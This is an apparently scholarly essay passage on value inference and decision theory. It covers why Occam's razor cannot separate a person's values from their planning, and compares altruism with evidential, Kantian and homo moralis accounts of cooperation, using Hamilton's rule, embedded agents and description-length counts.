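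The definition of a *c*-reasonable language also covers a fourth conversion, which reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward function. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward function R as *p* would treat −R. Then (−*p*, −R) gives the same policy as (*p*, R), and their lengths differ by at most *c*. For example, a mother who loves her children and is fairly good at helping them can also be described, at about the same length, as wishing them harm and being just as good at acting against that wish.

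Armstrong and Mindermann also consider whether other measures of simplicity would help. One could penalise running time, as Levin's measure Kt does. The greedy planner has to run π once for each available act, so with 20 acts it takes about 20 times as long as π, which adds about 4.3 bits to Kt. A planner that can read the reward function's source code can avoid this by recognising the wrapper and running π only once. The indifferent planner never uses the rewards, so it takes hardly longer than π.

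Limiting the length of only one half doesn't help, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Another suggestion was to require the two halves to be of similar length, but one can get around this by dividing the states with a simple test and using the indifferent pair in some and the greedy pair in the others.

Less artificial examples also allow the same behaviour to be explained by either values or planning. Suppose that propaganda, drugs or brain surgery changes what a person does. She could be as rational as ever with different values, or her values could be unchanged and something could have overridden her planner. Both descriptions fit her conduct before and after. Armstrong and Mindermann prefer the second, which allows us to say that somebody has interfered with her.

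### Is the true pair longer than the degenerate ones?

Occam's razor misleads an observer only if the pair that people would recognise as correct is also clearly longer than the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give three arguments.

The first is that a correct pair contains a lot of detail about human error. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A correct pair must specify how large this effect is in every situation and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The indifferent and greedy pairs imply that the person makes no mistakes, so they need no bits to describe errors.

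Their second argument is that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and within one person over time, so choosing a particular pair takes information that is not in the policy. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from conduct, without success.

A reply on LessWrong argued that Occam's razor may be sufficient, because the correct pair could be the simplest way to generate the person's policy. The proposition about degenerate pairs doesn't rule this out. Those pairs are built from the policy, so if the shortest program for the policy works by applying the person's real planner to her real values, the degenerate pairs are slightly longer than the correct one. The three arguments show that the correct pair is complex, but the policy it generates is complex too.

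The critic also objected that the same argument could be used to conclude that Occam's razor cannot guide physicists, which few people accept. A physical theory combines laws with initial conditions, and it also has degenerate versions. The initial state could be an empty void, with a single law stating that the whole of history then happens. Or the initial conditions could contain all of history, with laws that do nothing.

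One of the paper's two authors answered that the cases differ. Physicists want to predict events, which corresponds to predicting the person's policy, and Occam's razor can help with that. Dividing the policy into values and planning is a further step that unlimited data and computing power would not complete. The critic replied that physicists also face a further step, because they need to separate laws from initial conditions to say what would have happened if things had started differently.

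The author and the critic also disagreed about how much information a correct pair contains. Such a pair determines both what the person does and how far each act falls short of what would be best for her. The author concluded that it must be longer than a program that determines only what she does. The critic thought the author had assumed the point at issue. The answer depends on how many extra bits are needed to specify her errors, given the shortest program for her policy. Few are needed if that program already contains her values and her planning as separate parts, but many may be needed if it simulates her neurons and no part of it corresponds to her values.

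The author took people's failure to find a simple way to infer values from behaviour as evidence that the number of extra bits is large. This evidence is weak, because a simple method might depend on the shortest program for a person's policy, which nobody has found and no general method can reliably find. The critic suspected that the simplest generator of human behaviour does not divide neatly into values and planning, so he ended up doubting that Occam's razor was enough.

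Another participant suggested using what people say, such as "if I were more rational, I would be exercising". The author pointed out that speaking is also behaviour. To treat a remark as evidence about values, the observer has to assume something about when people tell the truth and whether they understand their own minds.

The reversed pair is harder to exclude than the other three degenerate pairs. Excluding those by name takes about two bits, though near-variants would remain. But reversing the signs twice restores the original pair, so the loving mother and her malevolent double differ in complexity by at most *c*. The critic answered that a description with a needless double negation is still a little longer, and that Occam's razor deals with such additions everywhere else. That answer works if the shortest description starts from the correct pair, which the theorem does not guarantee.

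### Do short utility functions pick out real goals?

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, ask more generally which systems one can treat as if they were pursuing a goal. They consider only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, possibly with some randomness, and ignore its internal workings. They then connect the system to a "teleo-environment", an environment with a success condition. At each step, success occurs with a probability that depends on what has happened so far. A policy is optimal if it maximises the probability that success occurs at least once.

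They prove that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the only optimal policy for some teleo-environment. One direction is unsurprising given the wrapper, because one can design a success condition that penalises every departure from a given deterministic policy. The other direction holds because if tossing a coin between two acts is optimal, then always choosing one of them is optimal too, so the coin-tossing policy is not the only optimal one.

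In general, many teleo-environments have the same deterministic policy as their only optimum, so an observer cannot work out the goal from conduct alone, even when the conduct can be worked out from the goal and the environment. McGregor and colleagues consider it optional to treat a system as an agent, and they question whether its behaviour could even in principle show whether it is one.

In their triangle experiment, Orseau and colleagues did tell agents from devices by their paths, which seems to conflict with this. But they allowed only four goals, none of them made by wrapping a path, so their result did not depend merely on some goal fitting the path. A short utility function that predicts a lot of behaviour has some claim to be more than a relabelling, though the strength of that claim depends on the prior.

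Such a function may not describe anything real inside the agent. In the LessWrong discussion, the paper's author said that the division into planner and reward is not a natural fact about the world, and that we adopt it to predict people or satisfy their preferences. If he is right, the question of whether the traveller really cares about promises or really decides at the policy level may have no answer beyond which description is more useful.

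An example in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper suggests the opposite. Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to please him by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but either explains the call. Reading her algorithm could show which one she has. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half, she wants him to win. This works only if the variables in the algorithm mean what their names suggest.

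McGregor and colleagues also consider agents that cannot use every policy. In one example, taken from the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver must choose at identical junctions without remembering whether he has passed one before. Suppose he needs the second of two exits. If he always turns off, he takes the first, and if he never turns off, he misses both. If he tosses a fair coin at each junction, he succeeds with probability 1/4, and no other policy without memory does as well. Random behaviour can therefore be uniquely optimal for an agent with a restricted choice of policies, even when it could not be for an agent that can use any policy. The restricted-rule explanation is similar, but the restriction is on decision theories.

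### From arbitrary planners to a short list of rules

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows any function as a planner, while Barta and Perplexed are arguing about a short list of decision rules. Neither would accept "return π whatever the rewards" as a decision theory, because they use the term for a general procedure that can be combined with many different values and beliefs. A planner is also broader because it includes the agent's beliefs. A traveller who pays only because he wrongly thinks that the driver can still take him back to the desert has an unusual planner but an ordinary decision rule.

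If the decision rule must be causal, evidential or policy-level decision theory, the first part of the no-free-lunch theorem no longer holds. With a fixed selfish utility function and fixed beliefs, these three rules give at most three policies, apart from ties. For example, suppose a woman gives money anonymously to a stranger, nobody has predicted her choice, and nobody else's choice is correlated with hers. If she gains nothing from giving, none of the three rules would lead a selfish agent to do the same. Adding a term for the stranger's welfare to her utility function easily explains the gift.

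The second part still holds for the causal rule, because the wrapper provides a utility function for every deterministic policy. So even with a short list of rules, the added-value explanation can fit any deterministic behaviour, while the restricted-rule explanation can fit only some of it. A simplicity prior penalises this flexibility, since an arbitrary utility function takes about as many bits to specify as the policy it reproduces. Excluding wrappers altogether would also require limiting the utility terms to a list, such as money, other people's welfare and kept promises.

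Armstrong and Mindermann call restrictions of this kind normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational, and an observer cannot derive them from conduct alone. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share such assumptions because they routinely agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Barta and Perplexed share several. Both assume that a traveller who pays is neither indifferent to everything nor trying to frustrate his own wishes, and their short list of rules leaves out the anti-greedy planner.

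Once the degenerate pairs are excluded, two serious candidates remain, the causal reasoner with an extra term, (C, S+T), and the selfish policy-level reasoner, (P, S). The theorem places the degenerate pairs within *c* bits of the simplest pair but does not determine how far above that minimum any other pair lies, so it does not rank the two candidates. If the simplest compatible pair takes 300 bits and *c* is 50, the candidates might take 310 and 314 bits, or 310 and 900. To compare them, one has to first check that they prescribe the same acts in the situations where the agent has to choose, then write out their particular rules and terms.

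## When do caring about others and a different decision theory lead to the same choices?

A causal reasoner may give up money to benefit another person because she cares about him, and a selfish reasoner may do the same because she expects him to choose as she does. If her contribution and his add up, the two reasoners can make the same choices in every case. If the contributions reinforce or replace each other, the reasoners can choose differently, and only an unusual kind of utility function makes their choices match.

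### The donation game

In the donation game, each of two players can pay 1 to give the other 3. They decide at the same time and cannot communicate. Paying is cooperating, and keeping the money is defecting. If both cooperate, each gains 2, and if both defect, each gets nothing. A player who cooperates alone loses 1 while the other gains 3. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, since each player does better by 1 if she defects, whatever the other does.

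The altruist is a causal reasoner whose utility is her own payoff plus α (alpha) times the other player's. Whatever he does, cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 and raises his by 3, so it changes her utility by 3α − 1. She cooperates if α is above 1/3.

A selfish evidential reasoner cares only about her own payoff but believes in a correlation κ with the other player. If *q* is again the probability that he cooperates when the correlation plays no part, cooperating is worth

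κ × 2 + (1 − κ) × (3*q* − 1),

and defecting is worth

(1 − κ) × 3*q*.

The difference is 3κ − 1, so she cooperates if κ is above 1/3. A policy-level reasoner makes the same calculation if the other player's choice depends on the same procedure as hers.

An observer cannot tell the altruist from the evidential reasoner by changing the payoffs. With a benefit *b* and a cost *c*, the altruist cooperates when α*b* > *c* and the evidential reasoner when κ*b* > *c*. Suppose a woman pays 1 to give someone 3 but refuses to pay 1 to give him 2. The observer can conclude that her multiplier on *b* lies between 1/3 and 1/2, but not whether it measures her concern for him or her belief about him.

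### Hamilton's rule

Biologists have a rule of the same form. The biologist William Hamilton proposed in 1964 that natural selection favours a gene for helping others when *rb* > *c*, where *b* and *c* are the benefit and cost in offspring and *r* measures how closely the helper and the recipient are related. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour*, derive the rule in a simple model. In each generation of a very large population, individuals pair up and play the donation game for offspring. Some carry a gene that makes them help and the others never help. Relatedness is a difference between two probabilities:

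*r* = P(partner helps, given that one helps) − P(partner helps, given that one does not).

Relatedness, *r*, is 0 if individuals pair up at random and 1 if each type meets only its own kind. Helpers become more common exactly when *rb* > *c*. If the benefit *b* is 3 and the cost *c* is 1, helping spreads between full siblings, for whom *r* is 1/2, but not between half-siblings, for whom it is 1/4.

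The correlation κ is a difference of the same kind. The other player cooperates with probability κ + (1 − κ)*q* if the evidential reasoner cooperates, and with probability (1 − κ)*q* if she defects. Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves κ.

Okasha and Martens's animals do not choose anything, since their genes fix what they do. But biologists often ask what an animal behaves as if it were trying to maximise. Okasha and Martens compare two candidates, writing V(*i*, *j*) for the payoff of an individual who does *i* when its partner does *j*:

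- Inclusive fitness, as they define it for games, is V(*i*, *j*) + *r*V(*j*, *i*), the individual's own payoff plus *r* times its partner's.
- A formula that the biologist Alan Grafen proposed in 1979 is *r*V(*i*, *i*) + (1 − *r*)V(*i*, *j*). It averages what the individual would get if its partner acted as it does and what it gets given the partner's actual behaviour.

The altruist's utility function has the same form as inclusive fitness, and the evidential reasoner's expected payoff the same form as Grafen's formula. In the donation game, the value of cooperating minus the value of defecting is *rb* − *c* on both measures, whatever the partner does. Rational players who maximise either quantity therefore make the choice that natural selection would favour.

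The philosopher Brian Skyrms made the link to decision theory explicit in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), where he argued that biologists should calculate fitness the way Richard Jeffrey, a founder of evidential decision theory, calculated expected utility. *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"* (Skyrms 2002) applies this to helping behaviour. If animals pair up at random, a strategy's expected fitness depends on how common each kind of partner is in the whole population. If they don't, it depends on how common each kind is among the partners of animals with that strategy. Jeffrey's agent likewise weights outcomes by their probability given her own act. Hamilton's rule follows from this calculation in a few lines.

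Hamilton described the same quantity in terms that sound more like concern for others. He started with an individual's offspring, subtracted those it owed to help from neighbours, and added the offspring that others owed to its help, weighted by relatedness. Skyrms points out that the amounts subtracted and added are equal for an average helper, so inclusive fitness in Hamilton's original sense is ordinary expected fitness calculated a different way. Hamilton liked his method because it let him look at evolution from the standpoint of an individual that makes decisions.

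Even when two accounts give the same totals, only one may describe the causes correctly. In *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*, Martens compares inclusive fitness with a "direct fitness" method that gives the same results. He argues, by analogy with causal decision theory, that only inclusive fitness unambiguously separates the causes of an animal's success. Barta and Perplexed disagreed similarly about explanations that predict the same conduct.

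### A bonus for cooperating together

The agreement between the altruist and the evidential reasoner depends on additive payoffs, meaning that a player's contribution has the same effect whether or not the other contributes. If each player gets an extra 0.8 when both cooperate, the row player's payoffs, with her own act first, are 2.8 for cooperate-cooperate, −1 for cooperate-defect, 3 for defect-cooperate and 0 for defect-defect.

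Suppose α and κ are both 0.3, and the other player defects unless the correlation makes him act as the first player does. The altruist considers only what her act causes, so she takes his defection as given.

| Her act | Altruist (α = 0.3) | Evidential reasoner (κ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 + 0.3 × 3 = −0.1 | 0.3 × 2.8 + 0.7 × (−1) = 0.14 |
| Defect | 0 | 0 |

The altruist defects and the evidential reasoner cooperates. The bonus doesn't affect the altruist's choice because it arises only when both players cooperate, and she is sure the other player won't. The evidential reasoner thinks that if she cooperates, there is a 30% chance the other player does too, so she counts 30% of the bonus in favour of cooperating.

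Changing α, the altruist's weight on the other player's payoff, does not solve the problem. With κ = 0.3, the evidential reasoner defects in the original donation game, where cooperating scores −0.1, but cooperates when there is a bonus. An altruist who is sure that the other player will defect scores cooperating at 3α − 1 in both games, so for any α she makes the same choice in both and cannot match the evidential reasoner.

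The altruist can also be the one who cooperates while the evidential reasoner defects. Suppose a second contribution adds less than the first, so that each player's payoff when both cooperate is 0.8 lower than in the original game, and let α and κ be 0.4. The altruist scores cooperating at −1 + 0.4 × 3 = 0.2 and cooperates, while the evidential reasoner scores it at 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.12 and defects.

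How often the altruist and the evidential reasoner disagree depends on what they expect of other people. In the game with the bonus and α = κ = 0.3, if the altruist thinks the other player will cooperate with probability *q*, cooperating beats defecting for her by −0.1 + 1.04*q*, so she cooperates once *q* exceeds about 10%. A group of such altruists may therefore all cooperate because they expect cooperation, or all defect because they expect defection. For the evidential reasoner, the difference is 0.14 + 0.56*q*, which is positive for every *q*, so she always cooperates. An observer who meets these altruists in a cooperative group would see them make the same choices as evidential reasoners.

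In Okasha and Martens's model, selection agrees with the evidential reasoner. The advantage of helpers has the same sign as

*rb* − *c* + *d*[*r* + *p*(1 − *r*)],

where *d* is the bonus and *p* is the proportion of helpers. With the numbers above, this is 0.14 + 0.56*p*, so helpers take over from any starting proportion. Players who maximise inclusive fitness could get stuck at mutual defection, while players who maximise Grafen's formula could not. Okasha and Martens conclude that when payoffs are not additive, individuals in their model behave as if they were maximising Grafen's formula, and in general not inclusive fitness. Other models, for instance with more partners or more complicated inheritance, may give a different result.

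Skyrms gives a starker example with clones. A defector gets 2 against another defector and 7 against a cooperator, while a cooperator gets 1 against a defector and 3 against another cooperator. If clones meet only their own kind, cooperators get 3 each and defectors get 2, so cooperation does better. Following a test that Hamilton published in 1971, one can instead add the partner's whole payoff to each individual's own. Two defectors then score 4 each, two cooperators score 6 each, and a mixed pair scores 8 each. It is now best to do the opposite of what one's partner does, so the test predicts a mixture of cooperators and defectors. Clones cannot score 8, because that requires them to act differently from each other.

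### Homo moralis

Grafen's formula can also serve as a utility function for a causal reasoner. The economists Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, do this for any symmetric two-player game. Let π(*x*, *y*) be the material payoff of a player who uses strategy *x* against strategy *y*. The person they call *homo moralis* has the utility function

u(*x*, *y*) = (1 − κ)π(*x*, *y*) + κπ(*x*, *x*).

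The term π(*x*, *y*) is what she actually gets. The term π(*x*, *x*) is what she would get if the other player did as she does. The weight she gives this second term is κ, her "degree of morality". If κ is 0, she is the selfish *homo oeconomicus* of economics textbooks. If κ is 1, Alger and Weibull call her *homo kantiensis*, after Kant's principle that one should act only on maxims one could will to be a universal law.

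A selfish evidential reasoner thinks that if she does *x*, the other player will do *x* too with probability κ and will do *y* anyway with probability 1 − κ. Her expected payoff from *x* is κπ(*x*, *x*) + (1 − κ)π(*x*, *y*), which is the same formula. In the game with the bonus, a causal reasoner with this utility function and κ = 0.3 is sure that her opponent will defect, but she values cooperating at 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2.8 = 0.14, so she cooperates. Allowing a richer class of utility functions than a simple weight on the other player's payoff therefore restores the equivalence.

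This is a strange sort of value, because one of its terms is a payoff that nobody may ever receive. Alger and Weibull argue that *homo moralis* is not irrational, because she has a continuous utility function over pairs of strategies. But they acknowledge that if players can choose at random, her preferences in general violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for describing someone as maximising expected utility. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 5 and mutual defection 3, while a lone defector gets 7 and a lone cooperator 2. If everyone has a κ of 1/2, *homo moralis* cooperates with probability 2/3 and strictly prefers this to cooperating or defecting for certain, whereas someone who maximises expected utility never strictly prefers to leave a choice to chance. A selfish evidential reasoner would make the same choice as *homo moralis* if she thought there was an even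 chance that the other player would cooperate with the same probability as her but randomise independently.

*Homo moralis* and the evidential reasoner make the same choices only while the weight in *Homo moralis*'s utility function equals the probability in the evidential reasoner's beliefs. New information can change that probability without changing the weight.

An example from Alger and Weibull shows this, although they use it to compare morality with altruism. A visitor arrives in a country where everybody always plays strategy A. Two A-players get 0.5 each, two B-players get nothing, and when an A-player meets a B-player, the A-player gets 2 and the B-player gets 1. A selfish visitor plays B, because that gives her 1 instead of 0.5. An altruist who cares as much about the other's payoff as her own also plays B. In both cases, the citizen she meets gets 2. *Homo kantiensis* plays A with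 probability 0.6, because that would be best if both players did it, and the citizen then gets only 1.1 on average.

An evidential reasoner who knows the custom would make the same choice as the selfish visitor. The citizens play A whatever she does, so her choice is no evidence about theirs and her κ is 0. Similarly, she defects in the donation game if she learns the other player's move before making her own, for the same reason that she refuses to pay the driver once she is in the city. *Homo moralis* with a κ above 1/3 still cooperates, and so does an altruist with an α above 1/3. Experimenters can use cases like this to distinguish between the explanations.

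One could restore the equivalence again by letting the degree of morality vary with the situation. Alger and Weibull suggest that a person may have one degree with family and another in the market, each matching how likely she is to meet people like herself there. They claim that evolution selects a degree of morality equal to this likelihood, although *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to their central result and a way to repair it. To imitate an evidential reasoner fully, the degree of morality would also have to fall to zero whenever the reasoner would stop believing in the correlation. The utility function would then have to depend on evidence about other people, which normally affects only beliefs.

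### Is Kantian optimisation a preference?

*How we cooperate … perhaps* (Roemer, 2015) assumes selfish preferences but changes how people optimise. In a symmetric game, each player asks which action she would most like everyone to take. She chooses the effort E that maximises V(E, E), her payoff when both players make the same effort. This is the case κ = 1. In the donation game, she compares a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with 0 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

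Roemer contrasts this procedure with "autarchic" optimisation, in which each player treats the others' actions as fixed and does the best she can for herself. When no player can gain by changing only her own action, the players are in a Nash equilibrium, the standard prediction of game theory. A causal reasoner optimises autarchically.

Roemer treats Kantian optimisation as a way of optimising mainly because people can cooperate without caring about each other. Two people may build a house together because each wants to live in it, and two hunters may catch a deer together because each wants to eat. Roemer thinks learning that cooperation serves one's own interests is less demanding than learning to care about others, so it should explain more of what people do. He also objects to the usual ways economists explain cooperation. Some add "exotic" concerns such as fairness to people's preferences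 and still look for a Nash equilibrium. Others derive cooperation from a complicated game with many stages, an approach in which he sees "something Ptolemaic". Barta similarly objected to adding a new value for each puzzling act.

The examples of the house and the deer support Roemer's distinction between cooperation and altruism better than they support his procedure. If neither hunter can catch the deer alone, a selfish causal reasoner will help as long as she expects the other to help. The procedure makes a difference when a player could gain by letting the other do the work, as in the donation game or Roemer's example of fishers who share a lake.

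Suppose two fishers each choose an effort, and each one's catch is her effort multiplied by the difference between 12 and their combined effort. Selfish causal reasoners choose 4 and catch 16 each, while Kantian optimisers choose 3 and catch 18 each. Two altruists who value each other's catch as much as their own can also settle on 3 each. More generally, Alger and Weibull show that if all players choose the same effort, and that effort is not at the limit of what is possible, the first-order condition for an optimum is identical for altruists and *homo moralis* when α = κ. But if a neighbour chooses 5, the altruist cuts her effort to 1 to keep the total at 6, while the Kantian stays at 3.

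Roemer proves that the Kantian solution is efficient in two-player symmetric games with a concave payoff function, meaning that no other pair of actions would make one player better off without making the other worse off. The visitor's game shows that the solution can be inefficient without concavity. Two Kantians in that game each play A with probability 0.6 and get 0.9 on average. Both would do better if one played A and the other B, for payoffs of 2 and 1, but they compare only cases in which they both do the same thing. Alger and Weibull note that the players could solve this by drawing lots for roles. Both could then follow the rule "play A in role 1 and B in role 2", which gives each an average of 1.5.

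One can redescribe every Kantian optimiser as a Nash optimiser with different preferences. If each player has *homo kantiensis*'s utility function, π(*x*, *x*), and treats the other's action as fixed, she picks the same action as Roemer's cooperator, and two such players are in a Nash equilibrium of the game with the new utilities. Like the wrapper in the previous section, this redescription moves part of the procedure into the utility function. But it uses one short formula for all symmetric games instead of listing the acts it has to reproduce.

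The two descriptions differ in how they rank outcomes. In the donation game, Roemer's cooperator has selfish preferences, so she would rather defect against a cooperator and get 3 than get 2 from mutual cooperation. *Homo kantiensis* ranks these outcomes the other way round. She gives the first a utility of 0, because that is what she would get if both players defected, and the second a utility of 2. If a referee let a player choose directly between the two outcomes, and nobody else had a similar choice, a player with selfish preferences should take the 3 and *homo kantiensis* should take the 2.

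A defender of the preference view could reply that *homo kantiensis* cares about how she herself plays, so her utility function does not apply to outcomes that a referee imposes. This reply preserves the equivalence, but a utility function that applies only while the agent is playing the game is hard to distinguish from a rule for playing it.

Kantian optimisation also differs from evidential decision theory, though both give the same answer when κ = 1. The evidential reasoner believes the other player will do as she does. The Kantian, as Roemer defines her, does not need this belief, because she only asks what she would like everyone to do.

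### Where a belief in correlation can come from

Without a belief in correlation, a selfish evidential reasoner defects in the donation game. Some correlations have ordinary causes. Alger and Weibull calculate how strongly people's types correlate under various ways of meeting, when one type is rare:

- For full siblings who inherit their values from one parent or the other at random, the correlation is 1/2. For half-siblings it is 1/4.
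- If a fraction *s* of couples separate after their first child and have the next with a new partner, the average between siblings is 1/2 − *s*/4.
- If each child of a lasting couple takes a parent's values with probability *v* and otherwise those of a random adult, the correlation is *v*²/2.
- If schools teach different business values and a graduate goes into business with a former schoolmate with probability *m*, and otherwise with a random graduate, it is *m*.

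In the donation game, siblings stay above the threshold of 1/3 unless more than two thirds of couples separate or *v* falls below about 0.82. But a correlation between types does not automatically give an evidential reasoner a reason to cooperate. If she already knows her type from introspection, her choice may give her no further evidence about her brother.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, 2025) derives a belief in correlation from the simplicity prior itself. AIXI has beliefs about its environment but treats its own policy as separate. The paper replaces AIXI with an "embedded" agent, which has beliefs about whole universes. Each universe is a program that generates both the agent's acts and everything it observes, including any other agents' behaviour. The agent therefore predicts its own acts as well as its surroundings.

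Meulemans and colleagues prove that, with a Solomonoff prior over such universes, the agent's policy and its environment always have positive mutual information. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one thing saves in describing another, and it is zero only when the two are independent. The result holds because a program for a universe with two similar agents can use the same code twice, which makes it shorter than a program for a universe with two dissimilar agents. The prior therefore gives more probability to universes in which the agent resembles others, before the agent has observed anything.

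The theorem guarantees only that the coupling, κ, is above zero, not that it is above 1/3. Suppose the agent's own program takes 300 bits, and an instruction to run it again for the other player takes 10 more. A universe with a copy then takes 310 bits, while one with a particular unrelated agent of 300 bits takes 600. The copy is 2²⁹⁰ times as probable as that stranger. But there are a vast number of possible strangers, and the weights of their programs can add up to nearly 1. If they do, the odds of a copy against any stranger are only about 1 to 1,024. If the strangers' choices are also independent of the agent's, κ is just under 0.001. That is far too low for the donation game and slightly too low for Yudkowsky and Soares's game against a twin, where the threshold is 0.001.

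Much therefore depends on the encoding. If the reference language has a copy instruction that takes no more bits than it takes to signal a separate program, the odds are even and κ is about 1/2. If the copy instruction takes one bit more, κ is 1/3, the threshold in the donation game. The invariance theorem permits such differences between reference languages. Meulemans and colleagues assume one fixed encoding of agents and observations.

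Experience can make up for an unfavourable language. Suppose the agent has seen the other player match its choice ten times, and that a stranger would match it half the time. The odds that the other player is a copy then rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, from about 1 in 1,024 to about even. In a single game against a player with no known history, the agent has no such evidence, so its κ depends mainly on the encoding.

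Positive mutual information also does not imply that the other player will do the same as the agent. A contrarian, who always does the opposite, is just as predictable from the agent's policy, and a program that runs the agent's code and reverses the output is only a few bits longer than a copy. If the agent thought a contrarian more likely than a copy, cooperating would be evidence that the other player would defect. The argument for cooperation therefore works only if copies are more likely than contrarians by enough to pass the threshold.

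An embedded agent can cooperate for entirely selfish reasons if its choices are strongly enough correlated with the other agent's. Meulemans and colleagues let their agents reason evidentially, so an agent that knows it is playing against its own copy cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They note that real agents may be alike because they have a common origin, as do organisms with shared genes or AI systems built from one base model, or because they arrived separately at similar solutions to the same task.

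Such agents need not agree on how similar they are. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if each agent initially gives the true universe some probability, the agents' behaviour approaches a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with the others'. The agents' behaviour approaches an equilibrium based on their real similarities only under further conditions. So two similar agents might keep defecting because each underestimates how closely the other's choices follow its own.

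The prior explains only why an agent believes her choice is correlated with her twin's. A selfish causal reasoner could start from the same prior over universes, be just as sure that her twin will choose as she does, and still defect.

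## Which has the shorter description, an added value or a different decision rule?

Comparing the two explanations by length requires writing both in the same language. A toy language shows how the comparison works and how easily its result changes.

### A count in a toy language

The language below is only an illustration. It can describe players of a two-person symmetric game and nothing else, so it isn't a reference language in the full sense. It has seven symbols:

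- V, followed by two acts, is the payoff of a player who does the first act when the other player does the second.
- *x* is the act the player is considering, and *g* is the act she predicts the other player will choose.
- "best" means "choose the *x* that makes what follows as large as possible".
- +, × and "half" do arithmetic. The operators come before the things they combine, so the language needs no brackets.

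Each symbol takes four bits, which leaves codes for nine more.

| Player | Program | Symbols | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish best-responder | best V *x* *g* | 4 | 16 |
| Altruist with α = 1/2 | best + V *x* *g* × half V *g* *x* | 10 | 40 |
| Player who picks the act that is best if both choose it | best V *x* *x* | 4 | 16 |

The last player is Roemer's Kantian optimiser. She and the altruist both cooperate in the donation game, but her program is 24 bits shorter. A simplicity prior based on this language therefore favours her by 2²⁴ to 1, or about 17 million to 1.

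Her real advantage may be larger, because she doesn't use *g*. The other two players need a way to produce their prediction. If that takes 200 bits, their programs grow to 216 and 240 bits while hers stays at 16. But most agents have to predict other people anyway, such as when driving or bargaining. If an agent's design already includes a predictor, consulting it here takes only the four bits for each *g*.

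The Kantian's advantage also depends on her acting as if the other player were certain to match her. A player with a correlation κ below 1 maximises (1 − κ)V(*x*, *g*) + κV(*x*, *x*). Dividing this by 1 − κ doesn't change which act is best, so she can equally maximise V(*x*, *g*) + λV(*x*, *x*), where λ = κ/(1 − κ). If κ is 1/3, λ is 1/2, and her program is

best + V *x* *g* × half V *x* *x*.

This program has ten symbols, as many as the altruist's, and differs from it only near the end, where it has *x* instead of *g*. Both players pay 1 to give the other player 4. The count covers the whole player, so it is the same whether we treat V(*x*, *x*) as part of her decision rule or as something she values.

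### A symbol for caring

Now suppose someone adds a symbol "care" to the language. It is followed by an act and stands for the player's own payoff plus half of the other player's, given the prediction. The altruist's program becomes "best care *x*", which takes three symbols, or 12 bits. The Kantian's program still takes 16 bits, so the prior now favours the altruist by 16 to 1. Adding the symbol has shifted the odds by a factor of 2²⁸, or about 270 million.

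Adding a symbol for "my payoff if we both do this" would shorten the Kantian's program to three symbols too, making the two programs the same length again. The idea of a short description does not determine which of these symbols a language should have.

In the thread under *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, Perplexed remarked that he and Barta had different "aesthetics" about what counts as a complication. Barta replied that Perplexed was entitled to his own aesthetics "but not your own complexity", then admitted that Perplexed was entitled to both and that the line was only meant to sound catchy. The admission is correct when the difference in description length is this small, because the invariance theorem lets each of them choose a description language that favours his view.

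### Costs that are easy to miss

The toy language has a symbol for one half, but most weights would have to be written out in binary. If an altruist's choices show only that the weight α lies between 1/3 and 1/2, the shortest binary fraction in that range is 0.011, or 3/8, which has three digits. If more choices narrow the range to a width of 1/100, α may need about seven digits, because each halving of the range adds about one digit.

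A decision rule that counts non-causal benefits may also need a number for how much weight to give them. Perplexed asked what that weight is and whether calculating it requires knowing our evolutionary history. Barta replied that the exact weight was beyond the scope of his post. If the rule weights causal and non-causal benefits equally, it doesn't need this number, but the agent still has to estimate how closely another person's choice follows hers.

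A utility term must also specify whom the agent cares about. Singling out one person among a thousand acquaintances takes about ten bits. A general description, such as "any child I have raised from birth", may take more bits but covers every child a parent will ever have.

A different decision rule also needs this extra description. One commenter asked Barta why a mechanism for recognising non-causal benefits should switch on when a person has a child. Barta replied that the rival theory must likewise explain what makes the parent's utility function change. Perplexed objected that it need not change, because a utility function already assigns values to states of the world in which the child exists. Even so, the function needs a test for whose welfare counts, just as Barta's mechanism needs one for when it applies. If both tests use the same cues, they add the same length to each description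 and favour neither.

The rule also needs code to detect whose choices are correlated with the agent's. The Kantian's four-symbol program has none, so she would cooperate with a machine that always defects. If a real person cooperates with friends but not with swindlers, the program describing that person has to tell the two apart. An altruist who cares only about friends needs a similar test, but it can be cruder, because recognising a friend is easier than judging whether a stranger reasons as she does.

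### What a full decision rule costs

Real decision rules also have to handle uncertainty about the world. The causal and evidential rules differ only in the probability they use. Fusco (2023) writes this probability as P_A(S) for the causal rule and P(S | A) for the evidential one, where A is an act and S is a state of the world. Barta likewise argued that an agent can keep the same values and change only the probabilities she uses to weight results.

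The two probabilities may take different numbers of bits to specify, however. An agent can work out P(S | A) by dividing her probability for S and A together by her probability for A. To work out P_A(S), her probability for S on the supposition that she does A, she also needs to know what causes what. The evidential rule may therefore be shorter in a language with no built-in account of causes. But this doesn't help to explain why the hitchhiker pays, because a selfish evidential reasoner refuses to pay once he is in the city.

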